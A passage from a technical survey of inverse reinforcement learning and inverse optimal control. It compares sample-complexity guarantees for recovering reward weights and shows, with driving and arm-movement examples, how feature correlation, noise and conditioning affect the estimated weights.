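Like the large-sample formula, the theorem holds even when no weights reproduce the expert exactly, and the estimate still converges to θ* at the same rate in n. The divergence between the expert's behaviour and the fitted behaviour then approaches the smallest value the features allow. In the earlier example where the analyst left out the distance to the car in front, the theorem therefore guarantees convergence to weights that reward jerk, even though the expert doesn't like it.

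Misspecification can also make the leading term depend on conditioning again, because G no longer has to equal βH. Suppose the driver's feature return has a variance of 0.05 along the weak direction, but the best-fitting model predicts 0.01. The weak direction then contributes 5 to the effective dimension instead of 1, and d* rises from 2 to 6. In general, d* is only guaranteed to be at most F²/λ_min, which is 900 in this example.

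The theorem also doesn't require the expert to visit every state. Many earlier results about recovering rewards did, which is impractical in a large environment where a sensible expert would never visit most states. Part of this improvement comes from the measure of error. Rarely visited states contribute little to H, so errors in their rewards barely affect the measured error. When each state has its own feature, as in the MountainCar experiment, a rarely visited state makes λ_min tiny, and estimating that state's weight accurately still requires the expert to visit it.

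### Random transitions

If transitions are random, the effective dimension of feature matching is

d* = βd + tr(DH⁻¹)

in a well-specified model, where D is the covariance that chance events contribute to the feature return. The commuter with the accident-prone motorway has βd = 1 and d* = 114.75/6.75 = 17, the same factor of 17 by which accidents multiplied the number of days needed. Near-collinearity makes such noise more harmful. If traffic lights add a variance of only 0.1 along the weak direction of the acceleration and jerk example, they add 0.1/0.01 = 10 to an effective dimension that was 2.

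The lower bound stays at order βd/n, so a gap opens between that bound and what feature matching achieves. Maximum likelihood should close the gap, because its effective dimension does not grow with the noise, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have not proved a finite-sample bound for the weights it estimates. Such a proof would have to handle curvature that varies from sample to sample, as Ostrovskii and Bach's proof does.

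The larger obstacle is computational, as a two-step example shows. At the first step, an agent can go to state y for certain or take a gamble that leads to state x or y with equal probability. At the second step, it can collect or decline a reward worth θ_x in x and θ_y in y. In the only recorded trajectory, the agent gambles, lands in y and collects the reward.

| θ_x | θ_y | Negative log-likelihood |
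|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.29 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.64 |
| −4 | 2 | 1.48 |

The middle row is the midpoint of the other two, but its loss is higher than either, so the loss is not convex. The probability of the gamble depends on the value of y minus the value of x, and although each value is convex in the weights, their difference need not be. A search that always moves downhill may therefore stop at a local minimum that is not the global one. Nobody has shown that this happens often in practice, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour offer no experiments, so it is unclear how much the problem matters outside constructed examples.

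### The slower guarantees before 2026

Under earlier guarantees for this kind of estimation, the excess loss, L(θ̂) − L(θ*), falls as 1/√n. One such guarantee comes from *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by the same two researchers. The paper assumes a bounded set of linear rewards and shows that enough demonstrations of sufficient length yield a policy that is nearly optimal under the expert's reward.

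The two rates differ because they rely on different bounds on the weight error. The excess loss is at most (θ̂ − θ*)·e, the weight error times the feature error, and the feature error shrinks as 1/√n. If we ignore curvature, we can bound the weight error only by the size of the permitted range, so the bound on the excess loss also shrinks as 1/√n. With curvature, we can show that the weight error shrinks as 1/√n too, so the bound on the excess loss shrinks as 1/n.

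In the acceleration and jerk example with 100 demonstrations, the feature error has a typical length of 0.14. If the weights have length at most 2, two weight vectors can differ by at most 4, so by the older reasoning, the excess loss is at most about 0.57. The large-sample value of the excess loss is 0.01, and lowering the older bound to that level would take about 320,000 demonstrations.

The older guarantees for the reward itself were also weaker. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat rewards with a separate entry for every state and action. Their method needs on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations to find a reward under which the expert is within ε of optimal. The squared distance to the true reward, ignoring changes that leave behaviour the same, is then at most proportional to ε.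 Halving the distance therefore takes 16 times as many demonstrations, whereas halving the weight error takes four times as many under the 2026 bound. The 2024 result also assumes that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum probability.

The "fast rate" of 1/n applies to a squared error or a divergence, so the error in a weight still shrinks only as 1/√n. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) compare the 2026 bound, which needs about 1/ε demonstrations for a divergence of ε, with methods that need 1/ε² for a shortfall of ε in expected reward. They warn that the criteria differ. The two requirements are compatible because the shortfall can scale as the square root of the divergence.

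Zhou and colleagues also prove a 1/n rate for adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy against a reward that is itself trained to distinguish the learner from the expert. Their bound covers a combined objective for the policy and reward, with penalties on both, but it does not limit how far the learned reward can be from the expert's.

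## What other sample-size guarantees promise

Papers on inverse reinforcement learning often state a sample complexity, the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy with a given probability. Depending on the paper, the guarantee applies to the expert's total reward, the optimality of the expert's policy, or the reward function itself. Any of these guarantees can hold while the individual weights are badly wrong. Below, ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted probability of exceeding it.

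### Matching the expert's performance

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng in 2004, and Umar Syed and Robert Schapire in 2007, looked for a policy that earns nearly as much as the expert under the expert's unknown reward. A short calculation shows how many demonstrations this requires.

Suppose each feature return lies in an interval of width w. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the averages of independent bounded quantities, a recorded feature average misses its true value by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2nε²/w²). Adding this up over d features and setting the total equal to δ gives

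n = (w²/2ε²) log(2d/δ).

With that many demonstrations, a policy that reproduces the recorded feature averages earns almost the same reward as the expert. The difference is θ·(φ̂ − φ_E), which is at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This bound doesn't depend on the eigenvalues of H because it uses the feature errors directly, whereas estimating the weights multiplies those errors by H⁻¹.

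In the acceleration and jerk example, if each feature return lies between −3 and 3, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that about 7,900 demonstrations bring both averages within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence. Under a normal approximation, at most about 500 are enough, because it uses the features' standard deviation of 1, while Hoeffding's inequality uses only their range. When both averages are this accurate, the matching policy earns within 0.15 of the expert. All these numbers are the same at any correlation, even if jerk is an exact copy of acceleration.

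Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour count Syed and Schapire's result among the slow 1/√n rates of the previous section.

### Making the expert's policy optimal

One can match an expert's performance without settling on a reward function. In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2019) instead look for a reward function, and accept any that makes the expert's policy optimal. Their reward r assigns one number to each of S states, and the expert chooses among A actions and never errs. They treat the expert's policy as known and use the samples only to estimate the transition probabilities.

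Each action that the expert rejects in a state has a loss, which is the discounted future reward the expert would lose by taking that action there once. This loss is linear in the reward r, so it equals f·r for some vector f that depends on the transitions. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no loss is negative. A reward of zero everywhere passes this test because it makes every policy optimal. Komanduru and Honorio therefore assume that some reward whose absolute values sum to 1 makes every loss at least a margin m. Their method considers the rewards that make every estimated loss at least 1 and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values.

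Suppose sampling errors change the entries of f by at most η. The reward with margin m, divided by m − η, still has estimated losses of at least 1. The chosen reward therefore has absolute values that sum to at most 1/(m − η), and its true losses are at least 1 − η/(m − η). They cannot be negative if η is at most m/2. Komanduru and Honorio show that this takes at most

(64/(αm²)) × ((S − 1)γ + 1)²/(1 − γ)⁴ × log(4SA/δ)

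samples, where γ is the discount factor per step and α is the smallest probability of reaching any given state in one step from the start. With α, m and γ fixed, this is O(n² log(nk)) in their notation, where n counts states and k counts actions.

In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Komanduru and Honorio (2021) used Fano's method to construct problems on which every algorithm fails at least half the time when given fewer than about n log n samples. The gap between the two results is larger than it looks, because the margin in these hard problems shrinks as the number of states grows, and α can be at most 1/S. With both substituted in, the 2019 bound grows roughly as S⁶.

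In one simulation with seven states, seven actions, a discount factor of 0.1 and a margin of 0.0032, the lower bound is about 370 samples and the upper bound is about 1.4 billion. At sample sizes near the lower bound, each of the five algorithms tested found a suitable reward in less than half of the trials. Success rates rose only at sample sizes well above that bound.

Neither result bounds the error in an estimated weight. If a commuter refuses every flooded road, flood weights of −0.01 and −100 both make the refusals optimal, so either estimate would count as a success.

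### Estimating every compatible reward

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) studies how to estimate all the rewards that make the expert's policy optimal, instead of picking one. These rewards form the feasible reward set. Each has a separate value between −1 and 1 for every state, action and step. The paper compares the estimated set with the true one using the Hausdorff distance, which is at most ε if every reward in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs by at most ε at every state, action and step.

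To guarantee this, the number of samples has to be of order

(T³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S),

where T is the number of steps. Metelli and colleagues write H for T, so their rate reads H³SA/ε² × (log(1/δ) + S). They prove it as a lower bound and show that sampling every state, action and step equally often achieves it, up to logarithms. The analyst may query any state directly instead of waiting for the expert to visit it.

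The extra S inside the brackets comes from the worst-case criterion, which requires the estimate to work for every reward in the set. The analyst therefore needs the whole distribution over S possible next states after each action. Work from 2021 and 2022 compared only one chosen reward from each set and did not need this factor. For 100 states, four actions, 20 steps and an error of 0.1, the lower bound is about 7 million samples at 97% confidence.

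Even knowing the feasible set exactly does not determine the expert's own reward. The set always contains the zero reward, for example. It depends only on which actions the expert ever takes, not on how often. The lorry driver from earlier sections uses all four manoeuvres, so the set contains only rewards under which all four are equally good. With weights on speed, jerk and distance, all three weights must then be zero.

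When the analyst restricts the rewards further, a tiny change in the transition probabilities can greatly change the feasible set. Metelli and colleagues give an example with rewards that depend only on the state. An expert chooses between two actions that each lead to state x or state y, and rejects the one that reaches both equally often. If the preferred action reaches x 50.1% of the time, x must be worth at least as much as y, but at 49.9% it must be worth no more than y. The two feasible sets are at least 1 apart, on a reward scale from −1 to 1, however close the two probabilities are. Linear models can have this problem too, since a state-only reward is a linear reward with one feature per state and step. The example is an extreme case of a weak direction, because the expert's choice hardly affects the chance of reaching x.

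*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) shows that estimating the feasible set takes at least of order S samples of the expert's actions, even if the reward and the transitions are both linear in the features. A linear reward has far fewer unknowns than a table of separate values, but the difficulty is in learning the expert's policy. If the analyst already knows that policy, the number of exploration episodes no longer depends on S.

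They therefore proposed a softer criterion, which scores a reward by how much worse the expert's policy performs than the best policy under that reward. For linear rewards with d features, on the order of T³d log(1/δ)/ε² expert trajectories are enough to estimate the expert's return, because the method averages features, as performance matching does. Exploring the environment to find the best policy takes additional episodes.

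Their example shows how little this score constrains the reward. An expert who values a muffin at 1, a cake at 0.99 and a bad vegetable soup at −1 always eats the muffin.

| Candidate reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Expert's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly right | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Wrong about cake and soup | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Wrong about all three | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The first two candidates score equally well, although the second reverses the expert's opinion of cake and soup. With one feature per food, two of the second candidate's three weights are off by about 2.

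*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) goes back to estimating a single reward, the centroid (average) of a bounded part of the feasible set. It gives a formula for the centroid and an algorithm that estimates it from demonstrations alone. The centroid is a well-defined target, but it need not be close to what the expert wants.

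### The reward function, averaged over behaviour

A softmax expert's choice frequencies contain information that the feasible set above throws away. If the expert takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), every compatible reward has the form

r(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + f(s) − γE[f(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and f can be any function of the state. One can therefore estimate π, take logarithms and choose f by convention.

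Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the f that minimises the average squared reward over the states and actions of the expert's long-run behaviour. For a single choice, this least-squares reward is the total reward minus its average. The lorry driver's average is 2.49, so the least-squares rewards are −2.49 for dropping back, −0.49 for staying behind, 0.51 for overtaking smoothly and −1.49 for overtaking abruptly.

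Suppose roughly D parameters are enough to describe the expert's policy, and the recording contains N steps. Belomestny and colleagues prove that the squared error of the estimated reward, averaged over the expert's behaviour, is at most of order

β²Dt/N,

up to logarithms. Here t is the mixing time, which is roughly how many steps the expert's situation takes to become unrelated to where it started. Choosing f by least squares adds no error of its own, because it is an orthogonal projection and a projection never lengthens an error vector.

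If the analyst assumes only that the expert's Q varies smoothly with the state, the error falls more slowly. With four state variables and a Q that has two derivatives, the squared error falls as 1/√N, so halving the typical error takes 16 times as many steps. A lower bound with the same dependence on N shows that no other method can do much better for such functions. These rates are for an ideal method that is given the exact transitions, but the paper also gives a bound for an estimator computable from the recorded trajectory.

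*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), by van der Laan and colleagues, uses a different convention. The analyst fixes the average reward in each state under some reference distribution over actions, for example by assigning zero reward to doing nothing. The method then computes a reward by combining a classifier that predicts the expert's actions with a regression that estimates long-run values. If the chosen function classes are rich enough, the typical reward error falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of observed transitions.

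The bound's constants grow when the reference actions are rare or when any action has a tiny probability. The bound contains the square root of the largest ratio of an action's reference probability to its actual probability. For the lorry driver, this ratio is 31 if the reference action is dropping back and about 4 if it is staying behind. In simulations with 2,500 trajectories, raising the number of actions from 5 to 40 made a single reference action much rarer. The mean squared error of DeepPQR, a 2020 method that relies on such an action, rose above 4, while the new method's error stayed below 0.5.

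Feature correlation doesn't affect either bound, because neither involves estimating weights. It matters again if the analyst converts the estimated reward into weights. Suppose the estimated reward for dropping back is too high by 1 and the other three are correct. The lorry driver drops back only 3% of the time, so the averaged squared error is about 0.03. But the only weights that reproduce these rewards are 2.25 on speed, −0.75 on jerk and 2 on distance, and the weight on distance is double the correct value.

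For a single choice with a linear reward, the average squared error of the least-squares reward equals β times the curvature-weighted error from the previous section, so it gives errors in weak directions the same low relative weight.

### Weights from pairwise comparisons

Reward weights can also be estimated by asking people which of two options they prefer, instead of recording what they do. Developers of language models train reward models this way. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a linear version, in which a pretrained network supplies the features and only the last layer's weights θ are unknown. In this version, the person prefers the first option with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ·x)), where x is the first option's features minus the second's.

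Let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over the n comparisons. When Σ is invertible, maximum likelihood satisfies

(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ*) ≤ C(d + log(1/δ))/(q²n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a numerical constant. The feature vectors have length at most L, the weights have length at most W, and q = 1/(2 + exp(LW) + exp(−LW)). This generalizes a 2015 result in which every option had its own separate weight.

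Of the guarantees in this section, this one comes closest to addressing individual weights. Its error measure resembles the curvature-weighted error, with Σ in place of H, so nearly collinear features again loosen the bound on the ordinary squared error. If the differences in acceleration and jerk each have unit variance and their correlation is 0.99, that bound is 100 times larger than it would be if they were uncorrelated.

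Unlike H, Σ does not depend on the person's choice probabilities, so the bound accounts for very one-sided answers through q. If LW = 5, as with a flood weight of −5, q is 0.0066 and 1/q² is about 22,600. The large-sample variance for such comparisons contains only 1/q, or about 150, so the bound can be very loose when preferences are strong.

If some direction never appears in the comparisons, Σ has a zero eigenvalue. Zhu and colleagues then measure the error with Σ + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number, and add λW² to the right-hand side. This keeps the bound finite, but the bound on the error in the missing direction is never much smaller than W, the limit that the analyst assumed at the start.

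Weights that are accurate by this measure can still lead to bad decisions. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which choosing the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large the number of comparisons n. This happens because the fit can badly overestimate the rewards of actions that the comparisons hardly cover. Choosing the action with the best worst-case reward over a confidence set instead makes the loss shrink as 1/√n.

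The analyst can also choose which pairs to compare. One comparison between two drives, where one has 1 unit more acceleration and 1 unit less jerk than the other, gives as much information about the weak direction as 200 comparisons at a correlation of 0.99. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing pairs that differ in directions the earlier comparisons cover poorly.

They also extend their analysis to maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and describe the result as the first sample complexity bound for that method. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound followed three years later.

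The table compares the five targets, leaving out constants and logarithms of the problem size where they are not the main term.

| Target | Data assumed | Rate | Dependence on feature correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's performance | n demonstrations | w² log(d/δ)/ε² demonstrations | None, and no limit on weight errors |
| Any one reward that makes the expert optimal | Known expert policy and sampled transitions | At most S² log(SA)/(αm²) samples; at least S log S on the hardest problems | None directly, and no limit on weight errors |
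| All rewards that make the expert optimal | Queries in any state | T³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε² samples | None for unrestricted rewards; restricted sets can jump |
| The reward function, averaged over behaviour | N recorded steps of a softmax expert | Squared error of order β²Dt/N, or slower for functions known only to be smooth | None until one converts the reward into weights |
| Weights, with error measured by Σ | n pairwise comparisons | Squared error of order (d + log(1/δ))/(q²n) | None in this measure; the bound on ordinary squared error grows as 1 over the smallest eigenvalue of Σ |

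## Weights recovered from optimality equations in studies of movement

Many researchers who study human movement estimate weights without modelling how often people err. In this approach, called inverse optimal control, they assume that a recorded movement is optimal, write down the equations that any optimal movement must satisfy, and solve them for the weights. They usually express preferences as costs to be minimized, so a cost weight of 1 on acceleration corresponds to a reward weight of −1.

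### From a trajectory to a linear system

If nothing restricts a trajectory, its total cost has zero slope at the optimum, because otherwise a small change would lower the cost. But most movements are restricted. For example, an arm has to obey the laws of motion and end at its target. The slope of the cost then has to cancel against the slopes of the constraints, each multiplied by an unknown number called a multiplier. For a limit such as a maximum speed, the multiplier cannot be negative, and it is zero if the movement stays below the limit. These requirements and the constraints themselves make up the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions.

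When the cost is a weighted sum of features, the slope equations are linear in the weights θ and the multipliers λ. Stacking them gives

K(θ, λ) = 0,

where the matrix K contains the slopes of the features and constraints along the recorded trajectory. The weights are part of a null vector of K, meaning a nonzero vector that K maps to zero. Any multiple of a null vector is also one, so the analyst fixes the scale, for instance by making the weights sum to one.

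The braking driver from an earlier section is a small example. The driver stops from speed v with deceleration A sin(πt/T) and chooses only the duration T. Stopping requires A = πv/(2T), so total squared acceleration is π²v²/(8T) and total squared jerk is π⁴v²/(8T³). Suppose the cost weights are 15 per second of braking, 1 on squared acceleration, and 0.5 on squared jerk. Differentiating each feature with respect to T gives one row of K per stop.

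| Speed | Chosen duration | Time | Acceleration | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 3.99 s | 1 | −7.76 | −14.47 |
| 11 m/s | 4.25 s | 1 | −8.25 | −13.50 |
| 20 m/s | 6.63 s | 1 | −11.22 | −7.56 |

Each row multiplied by (15, 1, 0.5) gives zero, up to rounding. One stop gives a single equation, which leaves the ratios of the three weights undetermined, so two stops from different speeds are needed to determine them.

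The method is fast because the analyst never has to compute an optimal trajectory, but the analyst does have to know which limits were active. If a driver travels exactly at a 30 m/s limit and the sensor records 29.8, the limit will appear inactive and the analyst will attribute the driver's restraint to the cost weights. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) points out that noisy or suboptimal demonstrations may not have the same active limits as the optimal one, and uses penalty functions to relax this requirement.

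### The recovery matrix

*Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018) addresses recordings that cover only part of a movement. The missing part matters because a person may accept a high cost now to reach a better position later.

They handle this with costates, the multipliers on the laws of motion. A costate measures how much the remaining cost would change if the current state changed slightly. One equation per step links each costate to the next, so the analyst can eliminate all of them except the one just after the recording ends. What remains is

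K(θ, λ_end) = 0.

Here K is the recovery matrix, and λ_end summarizes everything after the recording. With r candidate features, n state variables and m control variables, K has r + n columns and gains m rows with each recorded step.

The weights are determined up to scale if the rank of K is r + n − 1, because the null vectors then all lie on one line. Features that are not part of the cost receive a weight of zero. Under a mild condition on the dynamics, more steps never reduce the rank. If the rank stays below r + n − 1 however long the recording is, a second set of weights may explain the same movement. If the rank reaches r + n, K has no nonzero null vector, and the candidate features cannot explain the movement.

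Noise and rounding almost always give K full rank in real data, so Jin and colleagues examine its singular values instead. The smallest, σ₁, is the minimum length of Kv over all unit vectors v. The second smallest, σ₂, is the minimum over unit vectors perpendicular to the one that attains σ₁. Without noise, σ₁ is zero, and σ₂ measures how clearly the equations rule out every other direction.

The size of σ₂ determines how stable the answer is. Write θ for the whole null vector, and suppose measurement errors change K to K + ΔK and the null vector to θ + Δθ. To first order,

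KΔθ = −ΔKθ.

Only the component of Δθ perpendicular to θ matters, because the rest just changes the scale of θ. K multiplies the length of this component by at least σ₂, so the component's length is at most about ‖ΔKθ‖/σ₂.

For the stops from 10 and 20 m/s, σ₂ is 5.0. For stops from 10 and 11 m/s, it is 0.64, because the two rows are nearly the same. Suppose the analyst knows the weight on time and measures the duration of the 10 m/s stop 2% too long, an error of 0.08 seconds.

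| Stops used | Estimated acceleration weight | Estimated jerk weight |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 and 20 m/s | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 10 and 11 m/s | −0.21 | 1.24 |

The weights in the last row suggest that the driver prefers to accelerate. This is the same trade-off between acceleration and jerk that inflated the variances in the earlier example, but here a single timing error is enough to cause it.

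Jin and colleagues extend the recording until σ₂/σ₁ exceeds a threshold, which is 100 in most of their tests. Unlike a large condition number, a large ratio is good here, because it means the best weights violate the equations far less than any alternative. The ratio is informative only when the data are noisy, since with perfect data it is infinite even if σ₂ is tiny.

They tested the method on a simulated two-joint arm whose cost put weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the squared torques at the two joints. The movement had 2,000 time steps.

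| Standard deviation of the added noise | Average steps needed | Average relative error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 65 | 0.18% |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.17% |
| 0.001 | 289 | 0.10% |

More noise did not make the weights less accurate, because the method needed more data to meet the threshold. Adding four irrelevant features at the middle noise level raised the number of steps from 101 to 414 and the error from 0.17% to 0.32%.

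In another test, they used a linear system that settled quickly to compare the recovery matrix with older methods that ignore what happens after the recording. Most of the information came in the first ten of 100 steps. When the recording started at step 1, the older methods needed about 25 steps to find the right weights. When it started at step 3, they needed 60. With later starts, the older methods settled on weights of (0.018, −0.382, 0.924) instead of the true (0.507, 0.845, 0.169) until the recording reached the end of the movement. The recovery matrix gave the right weights after about 20 steps from any start.

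### How K relates to the curvature matrix

The weak directions of K are closely related to those of the curvature matrix H in the softmax model. Suppose the analyst has substituted the laws of motion into the cost, so that only the controls remain and no limit is active. Let C be the matrix of second derivatives of the cost with respect to the controls. At a low temperature β, a softmax expert's controls scatter around the optimum with covariance close to βC⁻¹. The feature returns then have covariance βKᵀC⁻¹K, and dividing by β gives

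H ≈ KᵀC⁻¹K.

The curvature is therefore small along any change of weights that K nearly maps to zero, unless the cost is also very flat in the controls. Since Kθ = 0, the curvature along θ itself vanishes in this limit. The recordings then hardly determine the scale of the weights, as with the very consistent commuter.

The residual, the amount by which a recording violates the optimality equations, is hard to interpret because it also depends on the matrix C. If the recorded controls are a small distance from optimal, the residual is C times that distance. The same residual can therefore mean a large departure from optimal where the cost is flat and a tiny one where it is steep. Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Projection onto Global Minimizers*, note that what counts as a good residual varies widely with conditioning, both between problems and within a single problem.

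### Noise inside the matrix

In ordinary regression, noise in the outcomes makes the coefficients vary from sample to sample without biasing them, but noise in the predictors does bias them. With one predictor x, measurement noise of variance s² multiplies the estimated slope by Var(x)/(Var(x) + s²) on average in large samples, and adding more observations does not remove this bias. Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem.

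The optimality equations, Kθ = 0, have the same problem because their right-hand side is exactly zero, so all the noise is in the matrix K. Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger (2023), in *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem*, point out that estimating the weights by minimizing ‖Kθ‖² is therefore inconsistent: the estimate approaches the wrong value as the data grow. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, had already proved this for methods that minimize violations of the optimality conditions.

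Suppose the braking driver stops equally often from 10 and 11 m/s, and each recorded duration has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1%. With the weight on time fixed at 15, least squares gives weights of 1.24 for acceleration and 0.36 for jerk even with unlimited stops, while the true weights are 1 and 0.5. With 2% errors it gives 1.75 and 0.07, which makes the driver seem almost indifferent to jerk. For stops from 10 and 20 m/s with 1% errors, both estimates are within 0.01 of the true weights. A small σ₂ therefore increases the bias as well as the variance.

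If the analyst knows which stops started from the same speed, averaging their durations before forming K removes this bias as the number of stops grows. Averaging the equations instead does not remove it, because the entries of K depend on 1/T² and 1/T⁴, and squaring the residual adds a term that depends on the weights.

Recorded joint angles cause a larger problem, because the equations usually contain accelerations. Computing acceleration from three successive angles multiplies the measurement error by √6 and divides it by the square of the time step. If angles are recorded every 0.01 seconds with independent errors of 0.1°, the acceleration error is about 2,400°/s². A smooth 90° movement lasting 1.2 seconds has a peak acceleration of only about 360°/s². Smoothing the angles first reduces the error but can distort the movement. A separate velocity sensor accurate to 1°/s would reduce the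 acceleration error to about 140°/s², because its readings need to be differenced only once.

Colombel, Daney and Charpillet used singular values to study how noise and different movement models affect the KKT matrices in *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control* (2022). According to *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet, 2024), the 2022 study found large errors in both weights and trajectories at a noise level of 0.1°. By contrast, *Projection onto Global Minimizers* notes that measured hip angles can be off by several degrees in studies of walking.

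The results from Jin and colleagues look much better at a similar noise level (0.001 radians, or about 0.06°). Their test is probably easier, because the true cost contained only two features, each tied to a different joint, and the simulated sensor took 2,000 readings per second.

### Correcting the trajectory along with the weights

When a recording is noisy, usually no nonzero weights satisfy the optimality equations. Qu, He and Duan (2024), in *3DIOC*, conclude that observation noise makes the problem almost surely unidentifiable from these equations, and they recommend a two-level method. The inner level computes the optimal trajectory for given weights, and the outer level adjusts the weights to minimize the distance between that trajectory and the recorded one. The noise then affects this distance but does not enter the equations.

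Aswani and colleagues prove that this kind of estimate is consistent under suitable conditions, including that the true weights are identifiable. They also prove that computing it is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm is likely to solve every case. The inconsistent methods lead to convex problems that are quick to solve.

Rickenbach and colleagues keep the optimality equations but estimate the true trajectory together with the weights. One version assumes a known type of noise distribution and finds the most probable trajectory and weights. The other looks for the trajectory closest to the recordings that satisfies the equations exactly for some weights. Both are consistent for linear systems with quadratic features, linear limits and zero-mean noise, provided the solver finds the global optimum.

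They compared these methods with least squares on the KKT equations in three simulated systems, repeating each experiment ten times. The table gives the average root-mean-square error in the weights. Noise is a percentage of the mean control input.

| System | Noise | Least squares | Trajectory and weights together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring and damper | 5% | 2.38 | 0.57 |
| Spring and damper | 20% | 2.89 | 1.05 |
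| Bicycle | 5% | 3.20 | 0.29 |
| Bicycle | 20% | 3.18 | 0.98 |
| Blood glucose | 5% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Blood glucose | 20% | 0.24 | 0.12 |

For the bicycle at 5% noise, the least-squares error had a standard deviation of only 0.001 across repetitions, so nearly all of the error was bias. Repeating the experiment would have made the wrong weights look very reliable. Noise in the matrix may not fully explain the bias, since that kind of bias should normally grow with the noise, and the error stayed at about 3.2 when the noise quadrupled. The new method's weights were 11 times more accurate, but its estimate of the bicycle's trajectory was no better than a simple average of the recordings, with errors of 0.0007 and 0.0006 respectively.

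Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet speed up the two-level method by turning it into a single optimization. It searches over weights, multipliers and trajectories at the same time to minimize the distance to the recording, with the optimality equations as exact constraints. These equations are necessary for an optimum but not always sufficient, so the fitted trajectory could be a saddle point or even a maximum, though the researchers did not encounter this in their simulations. They left out limits on the controls, arguing that people rarely move at their limits in ordinary tasks.

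Their test was a 1.2-second reach by a simulated two-joint arm. The five candidate costs were joint velocity, joint torque, hand velocity, joint jerk and the rate of change of torque. They added noise between 0.1° and 10° to each joint, at 11 levels per joint, and fitted one noisy recording for each combination. The new method took 0.549 seconds on average, while the two-level method took 8.240 seconds, 15 times as long.

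The recovered trajectory's error grew roughly in proportion to the noise, with a median of 2.37°. Bečanović and colleagues show the weight errors as a heat map and describe them as significant at only a few noise levels. In some of those cases the trajectory still matched well. They attribute this to correlated costs, such as joint velocity and joint jerk, whose weights can change a lot without changing the optimal movement much. Removing the bias of the KKT equations does not remove this insensitivity. Bečanović and colleagues suggest fitting several recordings at once, which should help most if the reaches differ enough to separate the correlated costs.

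### Three indices for linear-quadratic problems

In a linear-quadratic problem, the state x changes according to ẋ = Ax + Bu, where u is the control. The cost is quadratic in x and u, with weight matrices Q on the state, R on the control, and a third on the final state. The optimal control is u = −G(t)x, where the gain G(t) determines how strongly the control responds to each part of the state. When the movement has a fixed end time, the gain generally changes as that time approaches.

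*Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (Yu and Ni, 2026) estimates A, B and all the weights from the same recordings. The estimation has three stages, each with an index that measures how well the data support it.

The first stage estimates the gain by comparing controls with states, so it needs recordings whose states differ in every direction at every moment. The index c_X is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix X(t)X(t)ᵀ at any time during the movement, where the columns of X(t) are the recorded states at time t.

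The second stage separates A from B. The recordings directly show only the combined dynamics A − BG(t). If the gain were constant, a change in A could offset a change in B. A varying gain rules this out because A and B stay fixed. The index c_AB is the smallest eigenvalue of the gain's variation around its average, summed over time. With several controls, the gain has to vary in every control direction.

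The third stage solves the optimality equations for the weights. The index c_QRH is the smallest residual that a unit-length change in the weights can cause once the scale is fixed. It corresponds to σ₂ in the recovery matrix.

The weights are also ambiguous if the system has fewer controls than state variables. Yu and Ni show that changing the weights on the running and final states together can then leave the optimal control unaffected, because the extra costs add up to an amount that depends only on the starting state. This resembles the progress bonus for a journey with a fixed start and destination. Yu and Ni remove the ambiguity by assuming that the final-state weights are a known multiple of Q.

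The error bound for the third stage has a short proof. Let K̂ be the matrix computed from noisy data, K the exact one, and η the size of their difference. Let c be the version of c_QRH computed at the recorded times. The fitted weights θ̂ have a residual no larger than that of the true weights θ*, so ‖K̂(θ̂ − θ*)‖ is at most 2‖K̂θ*‖. K̂ also stretches any allowed change of weights by at least c − η. Hence

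‖θ̂ − θ*‖ ≤ 2‖K̂θ*‖/(c − η),

provided that c is larger than η. If η is 0.05, the factor multiplying the residual is about 2 for c = 1, 40 for c = 0.1 and 200 for c = 0.06. At c = 0.05 the bound no longer applies. The bounds for the first two stages worsen in a similar way as c_X and c_AB approach zero, and errors from each stage carry over into the next.

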